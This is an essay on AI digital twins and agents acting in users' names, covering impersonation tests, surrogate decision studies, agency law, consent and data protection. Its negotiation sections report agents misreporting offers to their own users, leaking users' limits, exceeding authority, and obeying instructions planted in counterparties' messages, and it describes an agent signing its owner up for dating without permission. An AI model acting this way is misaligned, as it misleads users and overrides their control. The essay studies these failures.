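Other people can judge an agent without having helped to write it and without examining their own minds. In an early test, researchers trained GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asked both ten philosophical questions. For each question, judges had to pick Dennett's answer from a set of five, four of them by the model, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 25 experts on his work were right 51% of the time, while people with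 no background in philosophy did about as well as guessing. The experts could evidently tell Dennett's answers from the model's to some extent, but they knew him mainly from his books, and few people leave so much writing on the subjects being tested.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tests impersonation in live conversation with a game for three people who know each other. One person, the judge, chats by text with the other two and has to work out which is a named friend and which is impersonating that friend. The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of students. The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, little better than guessing, and those who were wrong were still 72% confident on average. The students being impersonated therefore couldn't reliably prove who they were to people who knew them well.

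The researchers then used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that was already old by 2026, to build a twin of the paper's lead author. The twin's prompt contained his personality scores, notes on his style, a short autobiography, and passages retrieved from ten years of messages. Twenty friends, who had known him for an average of six and a half years, took part without knowing that one player was an AI.

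When the twin competed with a friend impersonating the author, the judge mistook the twin for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, judges picked the author in 13 of 20. Either result could be chance. Judges would have had to pick the author in at least 15 of the 20 rounds for the second result to be significant at the 5% level. The author was answering two chats at once, which may have made him less like himself.

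Judges noticed that the twin overdid the real author's habits. It used too many emojis and opened three messages with "Yo bruh". It also let an insult pass when he would have pushed back. One judge recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The rules banned personal questions unrelated to the topic, so his friends could make little use of such memories.

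In the student games, people mostly relied on word choice, typing habits, and how organised or outgoing someone seemed. They rarely mentioned values or preferences, so asking friends to recognise someone mainly tests how well an agent copies that person's manner.

Knowing the person helps judges spot an imitation, though. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), judges saw one volunteer's real replies alongside simulated ones. Seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often, while five strangers chose some simulated ones at least as often. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the strangers in the studies described earlier, who accepted chat replies as a user's own, were easy to convince. In *IMPersona* (2025), which had 114 participants and simulated 12 people, the judges knew the person being imitated, and even family members were sometimes fooled. The best fine-tuned model with a memory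 system passed as the person 44% of the time, and the best model working from a prompt alone did so 25% of the time.

Passing as the user may be the wrong goal for an AI twin that answers colleagues' questions while the user is away. *From Role to Person* (2026) treats impersonation by such a twin as a failure, because its job is to represent the absent user rather than replace them. It should get the user's views right while colleagues remain aware that the user isn't there.

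### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

When a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions, most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies of surrogates' accuracy. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 19,526 predictions, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned by law.

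Shalowitz and colleagues then compared surrogates with a rule that uses no information about the patient's character. It predicts that anyone will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios that allowed the comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

Even high agreement can reflect little knowledge of the person being represented. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so predicting yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.18 on this question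 and −0.02 on another.

Discussing preferences beforehand seems to help less than people might expect. According to *I Wish I Knew*, earlier conversations about end-of-life care may not make surrogates significantly more accurate, but do make them less likely to say they don't know. Fell's participants were similarly confident and unevenly accurate after spending an hour explaining themselves to an agent. The evidence is mixed, however. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review in which median agreement was 71%, includes a study that linked prior discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy.

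Ignorance of the patient's wishes may not be the only reason surrogates get decisions wrong. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences, although the law asked them to decide as the patient would. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* puts the share of patients whose wishes change unpredictably at about 30%, which limits how accurate any predictor, human or machine, can be.

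*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three statistical models, none of them a language model, that predicted whether 1,811 Swiss people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time. All three, including one that used only demographic facts, were more accurate than the participants' partners, so their advantage may be due more to how little the partners knew than to how well the models captured each person.

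Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to go further and fine-tune a language model on a patient's own words. When they wrote, they had not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype. They are encouraged by the 85% accuracy that Park and colleagues reported for interview twins, and write that similar accuracy on medical wishes would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. The twins matched only about 68% of answers outright, the same figure as for surrogates predicting patients' wishes. The two figures can't be compared closely, because many survey questions have more than two options, but the twins' result is no evidence that they would predict a patient's wishes better than a relative.

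*Proposing a Better AI‐Powered Solution to Predict Patients' Preferences* raises a different objection. A model trained on a patient's messages won't help if they contain no relevant evidence, and if they do, doctors and relatives can read it themselves, in context. The survey twins' poor results on questions far from their records partly support this. But the objection doesn't account for indirect evidence, such as the patterns across answers that Ahn and colleagues used in their regression, which nobody could find by looking for a relevant passage.

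### What standard an agent should meet

Earp and colleagues originally argued that a predictor would need to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates. They now add that an equally accurate one could still be worth having, because it would be quick, might ease the burden on families, and could serve patients who have no surrogate. The critics they respond to want a higher standard, either because of the cost or because a tool that overrules relatives should clearly outperform them.

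Matching relatives is too low a standard for a personal agent, because a rule that used no information about the individual patient did as well as relatives did. Unlike an agent, relatives also have a claim to decide for the patient that doesn't depend on accuracy, since they share the patient's life and many patients want them to decide.

A more important difference is that a user can usually be asked. Suppose that asking costs the user $c$ in time and trouble, a wrong decision costs $L$, and asking always gets the right answer. An agent that is right with probability $a$ should go ahead alone only if $(1-a)L$ is less than $c$, which means

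$$a > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If an interruption costs the user 50 cents' worth of attention and a mistake costs $5, the agent needs to be right more than 90% of the time to justify acting without asking. If a mistake costs $500, it needs to be right more than 99.9% of the time. An agent that is right 68% of the time should act without asking only when a mistake costs less than about three times as much as an interruption.

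The accuracy used in this calculation has to be measured on the kind of decision at hand, because a high average can hide poor results when the user wants something unusual. Fell suggests restricting agents to decisions on which they have shown good agreement, and presenting them as well-informed advisers instead of copies of the user. Fell's participants also wanted their agents to start as advisers, but they liked the idea partly because they didn't want to deal with energy tariffs themselves. Such users are likely to accept the advice without checking it.

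## What agents may say and agree to in a user's name

A user can check what her agent has written, but the recipient usually can't ask her whether she meant it, and may spend money or turn down other offers because of it. The man buying Matt Robb's keyboard, for example, made a wasted trip because he believed messages that Robb hadn't written.

An agent can misrepresent its user by inventing a fact. In one simulated sale, an agent threatened to go to other buyers, though there were none. It can misjudge a preference, as when Fell's energy agents supported slower car charging that their users opposed. It can promise something its instructions don't cover. An agent bargaining over an engineer's contract offered a lower hourly rate in return for guaranteed follow-on work, though follow-on work wasn't up for negotiation. And it can get the tone wrong. Suppose Lena answers a former colleague's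 messages in a single line. If her agent sends him two warm paragraphs, he may conclude that she wants to hear from him more often.

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. Software can check the agent's factual claims against the user's records and its promises against her instructions. Only the user can say whether the agent has misjudged what she wants, and only she or someone who knows her would notice that the tone is off.

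### When a promise binds the user

The law of agency developed around people who act for others, such as brokers and shop managers. The American Law Institute summarised the American version in its 2006 Restatement (Third) of Agency, which courts often follow. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told it to do or has led it to believe it may do. Wishes the principal never conveyed don't affect that authority.

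Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. A shop that puts a man behind the till can't cancel a sale by saying it had secretly told him not to sell that item. Ratification happens when a principal later accepts a deal that the agent had no authority to make. She can do this by saying so or by keeping the benefits, but she normally has to know the important facts first.

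The agent also owes the principal duties, which Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, lists as loyalty, obedience to actual authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Loyalty means acting for the user's benefit, not standing in for her. Candour means being honest about the facts, including when reporting back to her.

A comment in the Restatement of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent that bargains for a user is legally a tool, like a telephone. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about bereavement fares, and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. A court might treat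 a private seller more leniently than an airline, but she would probably have just as much trouble blaming the program.

### A piano sold too cheaply

Suppose Ruth lists her late mother's piano for $900 and would refuse anything below $800. Her agent accepts $650 from Omar, who hires a van for $120.

If Ruth had told the agent only to get a fair price, the sale probably binds her, even though the agent imitated her poorly. The agent had authority to settle on a price, and she had never mentioned $800.

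If Ruth had set $800 as the minimum, the agent had no actual authority to accept $650. But a court could well hold her to the sale, because Omar couldn't know about the minimum. The acceptance came from an account she had connected to the agent, and $650 is a believable price for a used piano. If Omar knew he was dealing with an agent, he could argue that Ruth had made the agent look authorised. If he thought he was writing to Ruth, he could argue that the acceptance looked like her own. Omar would have a weaker case if the agent had accepted $5, because he should have suspected a mistake.

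If Ruth reads the exchange the following morning and keeps Omar's deposit, she has probably ratified the sale, but she probably hasn't if she keeps the deposit without having seen the price.

A human broker who sold at $650 against instructions could owe Ruth the missing $150. If the sale didn't bind her, he could owe Omar the cost of the van, because someone who claims authority he lacks is liable to people who rely on that claim. A program has no money to pay either of them, so the loss falls on Ruth or Omar unless the company that supplied the agent covers it. Whether it does depends on its terms of service and on consumer law.

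### Whether agents keep to written limits

Ruth's case would be simpler if agents reliably followed explicit limits. Liu tested whether they do with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which an agent bargains for a simulated user over things like refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each user sets two figures. If Ruth's were $850 and $800, her agent could accept $850 on its own, would have to ask her about $820 and could never accept $780. Some users also want to approve the sharing of certain documents, and in 30% of situations the user tightens the limit partway through.

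Liu built 252 situations and ran each with seven tactics by the other side, including false deadlines, very low offers and, for comparison, a friendly approach. The other side follows a fixed script, so every agent faces the same opponent. If an agent reveals its user's limit, the other side offers exactly that amount and never improves on it.

An agent succeeds if it reaches a deal within the limits when such a deal exists, walks away when none does, and commits no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The 17 open-weight models tested succeeded in between 6% and 75% of 1,435 scenarios. A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92%, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built.

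Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. Most models were better at respecting a limit than at keeping it secret. They agreed to terms worse than the limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, but told the other side what the limit was in 2% to 80%. For example, an agent asked an internet provider for a $165 credit, then threatened a formal complaint if it couldn't get an agreement "at or above $145", and ended up with $145.

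To measure what such a sentence costs, Liu calculated how much of the available gain each deal secured:

$$\text{surplus} = \frac{v - r}{v^* - r}$$

Here $v$ is the value of the deal, $r$ is the user's limit and $v^*$ is the best deal a faithful agent could get. Suppose Ruth's limit is $800 and the best possible price is $900. If she gets $870, the surplus is 0.7. The fixed-rule program had an average surplus of 0.70, which fell to zero when one sentence stating the limit was added. When Liu added such a sentence to the opening messages of two language models, their surplus fell by about 0.3 in the negotiations that allowed a clean comparison. Current models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned, so a real opponent might reduce the surplus less than the scripted one did.

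Agents also exceeded their authority in 2% to 23% of negotiations, by accepting an offer they should have asked about or sharing a protected document. After a user tightened the limit, 13% of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

Liu didn't test the strongest commercial models, and turned off or reduced the step-by-step reasoning of models that offer it, so today's best agents may do better. But the task was easier than most impersonation, because the agents were told their users' limits as numbers. An agent that has to infer those limits can get them wrong, in addition to making the same mistakes.

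### What changes when the user takes part

In most tests of bargaining agents, the user exists only as a description in the prompt. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared this setup with negotiations in which a user took part. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, such as selling a bicycle or dividing camping supplies. In half of the negotiations, another language model played the user for one side. The user gave the agent some guidance at the start, answered its questions in private and had to approve the final deal, but couldn't see the messages between the agents.

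The researchers also ran two versions with a less active user. One user gave only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and the other took part normally at the start and then switched to such replies.

| The user's part in the negotiation | Change in payout | Agent misled its own user | Agent misled the other side or went beyond the agreed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.6% |
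| Stock replies only | −0.3% | 8.6% | about 4% |
| Guidance at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | about 4% |
| Took part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Agents with an active user got better deals, but they misled that user in one negotiation in seven. Mostly they misreported what had happened in the negotiation, which they did in 13% of runs. One agent told its user that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48. Another pushed its user to accept a price by saying that the seller wouldn't go lower, although the seller hadn't said that. The rate of misreporting ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

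Agents also turned their users' wishes into demands. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Such exaggeration appeared in 17% of negotiations with a user and 3% of those without. Exaggeration had little relation to how much money the agent got, and misleading statements had none, so both look more like errors than a strategy.

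It is less clear that the user's presence caused all of this. Agents without a user had nobody to mislead, so they provide no baseline for the rates of misleading users. The agents with a user also had to ask for her preferences, while the others received them in the prompt, and this could explain some of the exaggeration. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, identified the misconduct, and it may have been lenient with the two agents that had the lowest rates of misreporting, because they came from its own model family. But the misreports matter whatever caused them, because a user who approves a deal often knows only what her agent has told her about it.

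### What developers' rules allow

Anthropic's published rules for its Claude models mostly rule out posing as a user to someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation", but not to represent that party's interests. Claude may withhold information but may not tell even white lies. A Claude agent selling Ruth's piano could therefore refuse to tell Omar her minimum price, but it couldn't invent a rival buyer.

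The honesty rules make an exception for role play when both sides know the statements aren't sincere. Allaire's employees know they are talking to his twin, so the exception could cover what it says. Robb's buyer didn't know, so an agent that followed these rules couldn't have written "yep I'm here!" as Robb. The honesty rules apply only to Claude's own statements. When Claude helps a user write a message that she sends herself, its help falls under the rules on avoiding harm instead.

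OpenAI's rules focus more on whose instructions a model follows. The October 2025 *Model Spec* (2025) lists as a risk that a third party may mislead the model, for example with malicious instructions hidden in a website. The remedy is a chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defines this chain as the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It doesn't include the other side in a negotiation. Askell and Carlsmith likewise want Claude to treat instructions in other people's messages as information, not commands.

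Models often don't follow these rules. When Liu planted instructions in the other side's messages, the 17 models followed them in 5% to 57% of cases. Two open models from OpenAI, both older than that version of the Model Spec, did so in 30% and 35%. When a message claimed that agents had to confirm the customer's identity, one of Google's Gemma models gave out her passport number and home address. In the study by Pan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 misreported the negotiation to its own user in 15% of runs. The misreporting may not have been deliberate, but the user would still have been misinformed about the offer.

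### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

European law now gives people like Robb's buyer some protection. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required suppliers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Suppliers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking the systems' output in a form that other software can detect, but they got no extra time to start telling people. Such a mark wouldn't help Omar, because he couldn't see it on his phone.

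The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set a higher standard for agents, which must disclose both that they are AI and whom they act for. If an agent's supplier can't predict when it will interact with people, the agent must identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the AI Act doesn't use the word "agent", as Conventus Law pointed out in a comment on the draft. The duty to name the user therefore has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose that the agent is an AI.

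If Robb had been selling his keyboard in Lyon, Muse's first message should have told the buyer that he was dealing with an AI. Under the guidelines, it should also have said that the AI was acting for Robb. Neither a line in Meta's terms and conditions nor a vague word such as "assistant" would have been enough. The guidelines also require disclosure when someone seems confused about whether he is talking to an AI, such as a buyer who writes that he is outside the house, plainly thinking he is talking to the seller.

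These duties fall on the agent's supplier. A private person who sells an old keyboard has no such duty under the Act, although other laws still apply. The guidelines also exempt AI-written messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent. Merely being able to review a message doesn't count, and approving one by reflex probably doesn't either. Two agents that bargain only with each other don't have to disclose anything either, as long as their messages aren't meant to reach a person.

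Disclosure also has an uncertain effect on what the third party believes. If Omar learns that he is dealing with an AI, he may check with Ruth before he hires the van. But if the AI says it is "acting for Ruth", he could become more confident that it has her permission to sell. Either way, he still wouldn't know whether she would accept $650.

### What the safeguards cost

Ruth could catch all four kinds of error by approving every message before it went out, provided she read carefully and knew the facts. At 20 seconds each, approving 60 messages a day would take her 20 minutes. She may also stop reading and approve by reflex, much like the user in the study by Pan and colleagues who gave only stock replies. That user's payout didn't improve, and the agents still misled the user in 8.6% of negotiations. Wu's experiment suggests that even if Ruth reads every message, she may approve words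 she wouldn't have picked.

Approval works better when it doesn't depend on the agent's description of the offer. The software could show Ruth the message Omar sent and copy the price from his offer, instead of letting the model describe it. She would have more to read, but a misreported offer would be much easier to spot.

Ordinary program code can enforce limits on money without relying on the model to follow them. Liu tried this with one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the code prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements. But the model kept revealing limits and private facts in its messages, so its overall success rate didn't reliably improve. A checklist of duties in the prompt made no reliable difference either. A stricter approach borrowed from another benchmark reduced breaches, but the agent reached deals in only 26% of negotiations instead of 59%, and its success rate fell by 7 points.

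Limits on topics are harder to enforce, because the software has to check what each message means. A filter that blocks any mention of Ruth's health might also block a necessary explanation that she can't lift the piano. A minimum price of $800 would have stopped the sale to Omar, but it wouldn't stop the agent from promising him free delivery.

An agent that asks only when it is unsure takes less of Ruth's time, but it has to detect when it is unsure. One approach is to have it state the probability that she would agree with a decision. These probabilities are reliable if, for example, she agrees with about 80% of the decisions to which the agent assigns a probability of 80%.

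Indirect evidence suggests that twins are overconfident. Fell's agents took firm positions where people were undecided, and in the study by Qi and colleagues, Claude almost never changed its answer about a voter, even when it was wrong.

An overconfident agent asks its user too rarely. In the earlier example of a 50-cent interruption and a $5 mistake, the agent had to be more than 90% likely to be right to act alone. An agent that puts its chance of being right at 95%, but is right only 80% of the time, would act without asking. Its mistakes would cost an average of $1 per decision, twice the cost of asking. The agent could make a safer estimate from how often the user has approved or corrected similar decisions. But it would have to ask many questions at the start, and this method can't help with rare decisions, such as selling a parent's piano.

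With fixed rules about when to ask the user, agents don't have to assess themselves, but the rules work only if the agents follow them. Liu's agents had such a rule and sometimes ignored it. Some also asked their users to approve amounts that the other side had never offered, in up to 27% of negotiations for the worst model and at most 7% for the others.

An agent could instead label its guesses to warn the third party. It might write "Ruth hasn't told me this, but I think she could do Thursday", and Omar would then know not to book the van yet. Labels take little of the user's time, but they can weaken her position in a negotiation. An agent that writes "I think she would take $800" reveals her limit, even if it clearly marks the statement as a guess. The agent also has to remember which statements came from its user and which it inferred. The agent that turned a target into a "non-negotiable"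 demand lost a distinction its user had just spelled out. Software could require a source in the user's records for every factual claim, but this would catch invented facts better than misjudged preferences.

Correcting an error afterwards takes no effort from the user until something goes wrong. This works well for a mistaken meeting time, but badly once someone has relied on the error. Omar has already paid for the van, and if Ruth knows about the sale and waits too long to object, her silence may count as approval. The cause of the error may also remain after the correction, for example in a stored memory that the user can't delete separately.

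Corrections also require a reliable record of what the agent has promised. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models negotiate over shared resources in 720 games, and the models sometimes lost track of commitments from one turn to the next. A log kept outside the model would let Ruth see every promise in one place, but she would need to take the time to read it.

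For larger sums, the agent could accept provisionally and tell Omar that the sale becomes final in 24 hours unless Ruth objects. Omar would wait to hire the van, and Ruth could still refuse the $650 without breaking her word. However, Omar may buy another piano in the meantime.

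## Consent to being simulated

Ruth chose to connect an agent to her account, though she never agreed to sell the piano for $650. Other people never make such a choice, because someone who holds their messages or recordings makes a twin of them without asking. Those who do agree may find that the twin does much more than they had in mind.

### Four permissions

Suppose Lena's employer wants an agent to impersonate her and answer her colleagues' questions while she is on leave. The employer is asking her to consent to four things: collecting her messages, building the agent from them, letting it speak to other people, and letting it speak about a particular matter, such as whether a client's deadline can move.

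Consent to one step in creating a digital twin doesn't cover the next, because each step exposes the person to something new. Someone who shares her messages about invoices, for example, hasn't agreed to have a program estimate her vote. A twin built from those messages also produces things she has never said. Park and colleagues give the example of a participant who mentions being a student, from which the model infers that he probably has no supervisor at work. In the 2024 version of their study, which they later updated with a newer model, the twins matched participants' answers about whom they had backed in the 2016 presidential election 77% of the time.

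If only Lena can question the twin, its mistakes do little harm. Once it speaks to her colleagues, they may take its words for hers. It also matters what the twin talks about. She might be glad for it to explain how she files invoices but appalled if it gave her opinion of a colleague who was up for promotion.

The Beijing Internet Court distinguished between the first two permissions in a 2024 case. A voice actor had made recordings for a media company, which passed them to a software firm that built an AI version of her voice. The court held that the media company's copyright in the recordings didn't entitle it to let others simulate her voice, and awarded her 250,000 yuan.

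Consent also depends on what Lena thinks the twin can do. If her employer tells her that such twins are 85% as accurate as people are about themselves, she may picture something close to herself, but the interview twins behind that figure got about a third of the answers wrong. How accurate she thinks the twin is hardly affects her permission to collect messages, but it is most of her reason for letting the twin speak. She could also underestimate the twin and hand over ten years of messages because she thinks it is a toy.

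A trial run may not correct either belief, since most of Fell's participants approved of their energy agents without seeing how the agents answered new questions. Lena would make a better-informed decision if she first answered a sample of the questions the twin would be asked, then compared its answers with her own and saw the score of a predictor given no information about her.

### A dating profile its owner hadn't asked for

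Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, installed OpenClaw, the program behind Moltbook's agents, to use as an assistant. To explore what it could do, he told it to join Moltbook and other platforms. According to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), a report by the AFP news agency, the agent then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening potential dates. The profile described him as someone who would build a date a custom AI tool and then take them on a midnight ride to see the city lights. He told AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

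He had let the agent use his data and arguably let it speak for him on a dating site, since that is a platform, but he hadn't let it speak for him about romance. A human assistant with the same instruction would surely have asked before signing him up for dates. His wish to meet someone makes little difference, because he might have preferred to do it himself, on another site, or after his exams. A more accurate profile would have answered his complaint about authenticity, but he would still have been on the site without his agreement.

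The story comes from his own account, and some caution is reasonable because people seem to have steered many of the agents on Moltbook. But his instruction was broad enough to make the account plausible.

AFP also found a woman who had given no permission at all. The third "most wanted" profile on the site, "June Wu", had nine matches and used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that someone had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used her photographs. If so, this was a familiar kind of impersonation carried out with a new tool, and the person tried to copy only her appearance.

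### Colleagues turned into files

In China, the argument about consent has centred on work. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program that builds an agent from a colleague's digital traces. The user supplies an alias and material such as email, documents, screenshots, or chats from Slack, WeChat or the Chinese work apps Feishu and DingTalk. A language model then writes one file on the colleague's working methods, such as checking authentication and input validation first when reviewing code, and another on how they speak and deal with people. Other agents can load one or both files.

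A user who makes a twin of a colleague can correct it by typing something like "he would not say that", and the program records the situation, the wrong reply and the right one. The colleague doesn't have to take part, so the twin may come to match the user's impression of him. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the twin is a faithful model of anyone.

By 28 May 2026 the project had about 18,500 stars (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and its public gallery listed 215 skills by 165 contributors. These numbers don't show how many colleagues have been copied. Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* (South China Morning Post) that the project spread partly as a meme among young workers worried about their jobs, and that its subjects included Steve Jobs and the Buddha.

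Companies have adopted related practices in earnest. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) describes Li Yao, a video editor who resigned and then discovered a clone of her voice in the company's advertisements. She spends evenings looking for these advertisements and reporting them, but new ones soon replace those that are deleted. Some workers have responded by sabotaging their work records. Within a week of Colleague Skill going viral, someone released "anti-distillation.skill", which rewrites an employee's documents so that they look correct but contain nothing useful. An employer who copies staff without their agreement may therefore get an inaccurate copy and not know it.

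An employer has some claim to what its staff know. Firms have long asked departing staff to write down how they did the job, and the file of working methods is a more thorough version of those handover notes. The second file is harder to justify, because the next engineer needs the review checklist but not in her predecessor's voice, and he wrote his jokes and complaints for people he knew. The program keeps the two files separate, so a company could use the first without the second.

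*When workers become 'skills'*, a commentary in Internet Policy Review, argues that existing rules do not fully settle who owns such skills, who benefits from them and who is responsible for them. Some experts quoted by Caixin Global propose "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value. That could settle who benefits, but a former employee might accept the money and still not want a copy of herself advising her old colleagues.

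### Other people in the record

A chat log has at least two authors. Suppose Omar agrees to give an agent five years of his chats so that it can reply as him, and many of them are with Lena, who hasn't agreed. The agent needs her messages too, because a reply like "yes, but don't tell Ruth" is hard to interpret without the message it answers. Fine-tuning a model on Omar's replies also requires the messages that prompted them.

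The agent might repeat what Lena told him, as agents on Moltbook repeated details of their owners' affairs. The same log could be used to make a twin of Lena. Colleague Skill has a setting for this, which works from private messages between people in a relationship. Zhou and colleagues write that this setting requires stronger consent than the workplace version, and that the files should stay under local control, deletable and private by default. Local control keeps strangers out but gives Lena no say, because the person who holds the log is the one who can edit or delete the files.

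Interviews can also reveal information about people who haven't consented. In a sample that Park and colleagues published, a participant mentions their father's breast cancer, though only the participant had signed a consent form.

Omar can't realistically ask everyone he has written to in five years. He could ask the few people he writes to most and leave out the rest, though the imitation would be somewhat less accurate. The software could also use Lena's messages to learn how Omar replies, but retrieve them only in conversations with Lena. Her news about a job interview would then be much less likely to come up in a chat with Ruth.

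### Who may question the interview twins

Park and colleagues had their participants' consent but still restricted who could question the twins. The software replaced names with pseudonyms, but a life story that mentions several jobs and an illness can still identify someone. The team worked with Stanford University's ethics board for more than six months on how to obtain consent. In the terms, they warned participants that their information might leak and that models might become more powerful, and promised to honour withdrawal requests for 25 years.

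When planning access, the team considered who could use the system, what they could ask, and whether they would see individual or combined answers. The team mainly worried that a user might ask one twin probing questions until the answers identified the person, even without seeing the transcript, or that someone might manipulate a twin into saying something defamatory and attribute it to the participant. The second tactic would work even if the twin was a poor likeness.

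The 2024 plan has two levels of access. Academic researchers who sign an agreement can get combined answers from groups of twins on fixed tasks, such as the surveys in the study. Researchers who want to put their own questions to individual twins must explain their purpose and the potential harm to participants, and wait for approval. This stricter rule implies that having one's twin answer a stranger's new question is a bigger request of a participant than being counted in an average. At both levels, questions go to Stanford's server, which logs them, and the full transcripts stay there.

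These restrictions hold back research, because outsiders can't test the interview twins as thoroughly as they have tested twins built from public survey data. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, calls for monitoring and consent mechanisms more generally. A university can enforce its terms because it holds the only copy of the data, but nobody has that control over a skill file that users pass around.

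### Data protection and a twin's guesses

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets people obtain a copy of their personal data, have errors in it corrected and, in some circumstances, have it erased. These rights clearly cover the messages used to create a twin, and they probably cover the twin's guesses about what the person thinks. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on the exam script of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, were Nowak's personal data, because opinions and assessments count if they are about someone. A twin's answer that Lena opposes a four-day week is likewise about Lena, even if it is wrong.

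Having the file corrected may be harder. The court also said that Nowak couldn't use the right to accuracy to change his wrong exam answers, since the script was an accurate record of what he had written. A company could likewise argue that its file is an accurate record of what the model predicted. The argument is stronger if the file gives a 70% chance that Lena opposes a four-day week than if it states that she does.

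Under the right of access, Lena could ask for the persona, any stored notes about her and the answers the company has saved. But the twin can answer almost any question, and these records wouldn't show her what it would say to questions nobody has asked yet. She would learn more by questioning the twin herself, which the right doesn't clearly include.

She can demand erasure if, for example, she withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping the data. This right can extend to a model's weights. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic that voice is not anonymous and so is covered by the law. The same reasoning should apply to an adapter trained on one person's messages.

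Political and religious opinions get extra protection, and using them often requires explicit consent. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that this protection also covers information that indirectly reveals such opinions. The protection would probably apply to a twin that works out Lena's politics from her messages.

European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so a company usually needs a legal ground other than consent, and must show that copying Lena was necessary. Chinese law also requires an employer's use of such data to be necessary for managing staff, according to Caixin Global, but workers struggle to prove that a company trained a model on their data. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so Lena probably has no claim under it if Omar builds a twin of her and keeps it to himself, though she would if he published it in a gallery.

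### Laws on digital replicas

Legislators have also written laws specifically about AI copies of people, mostly with singers, actors and deepfake videos in mind.

| Law | What it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | In force since 1 July 2024 |
| California, AB 2602 | Voice and visual likeness, in contracts for work | In force since 1 January 2025 |
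| Denmark, changes to the Copyright Act | Realistic imitations of appearance and voice | Draft published in July 2025, with a planned start of 31 March 2026 |
| United States, NO FAKES Act | Voice and visual likeness | Bill approved by a Senate committee on 18 June 2026 |

The California law comes closest to separating the four permissions. It applies to contract terms that let a company use a replica of someone for work they would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate for them. Agreeing to be recorded therefore doesn't by itself permit every later use.

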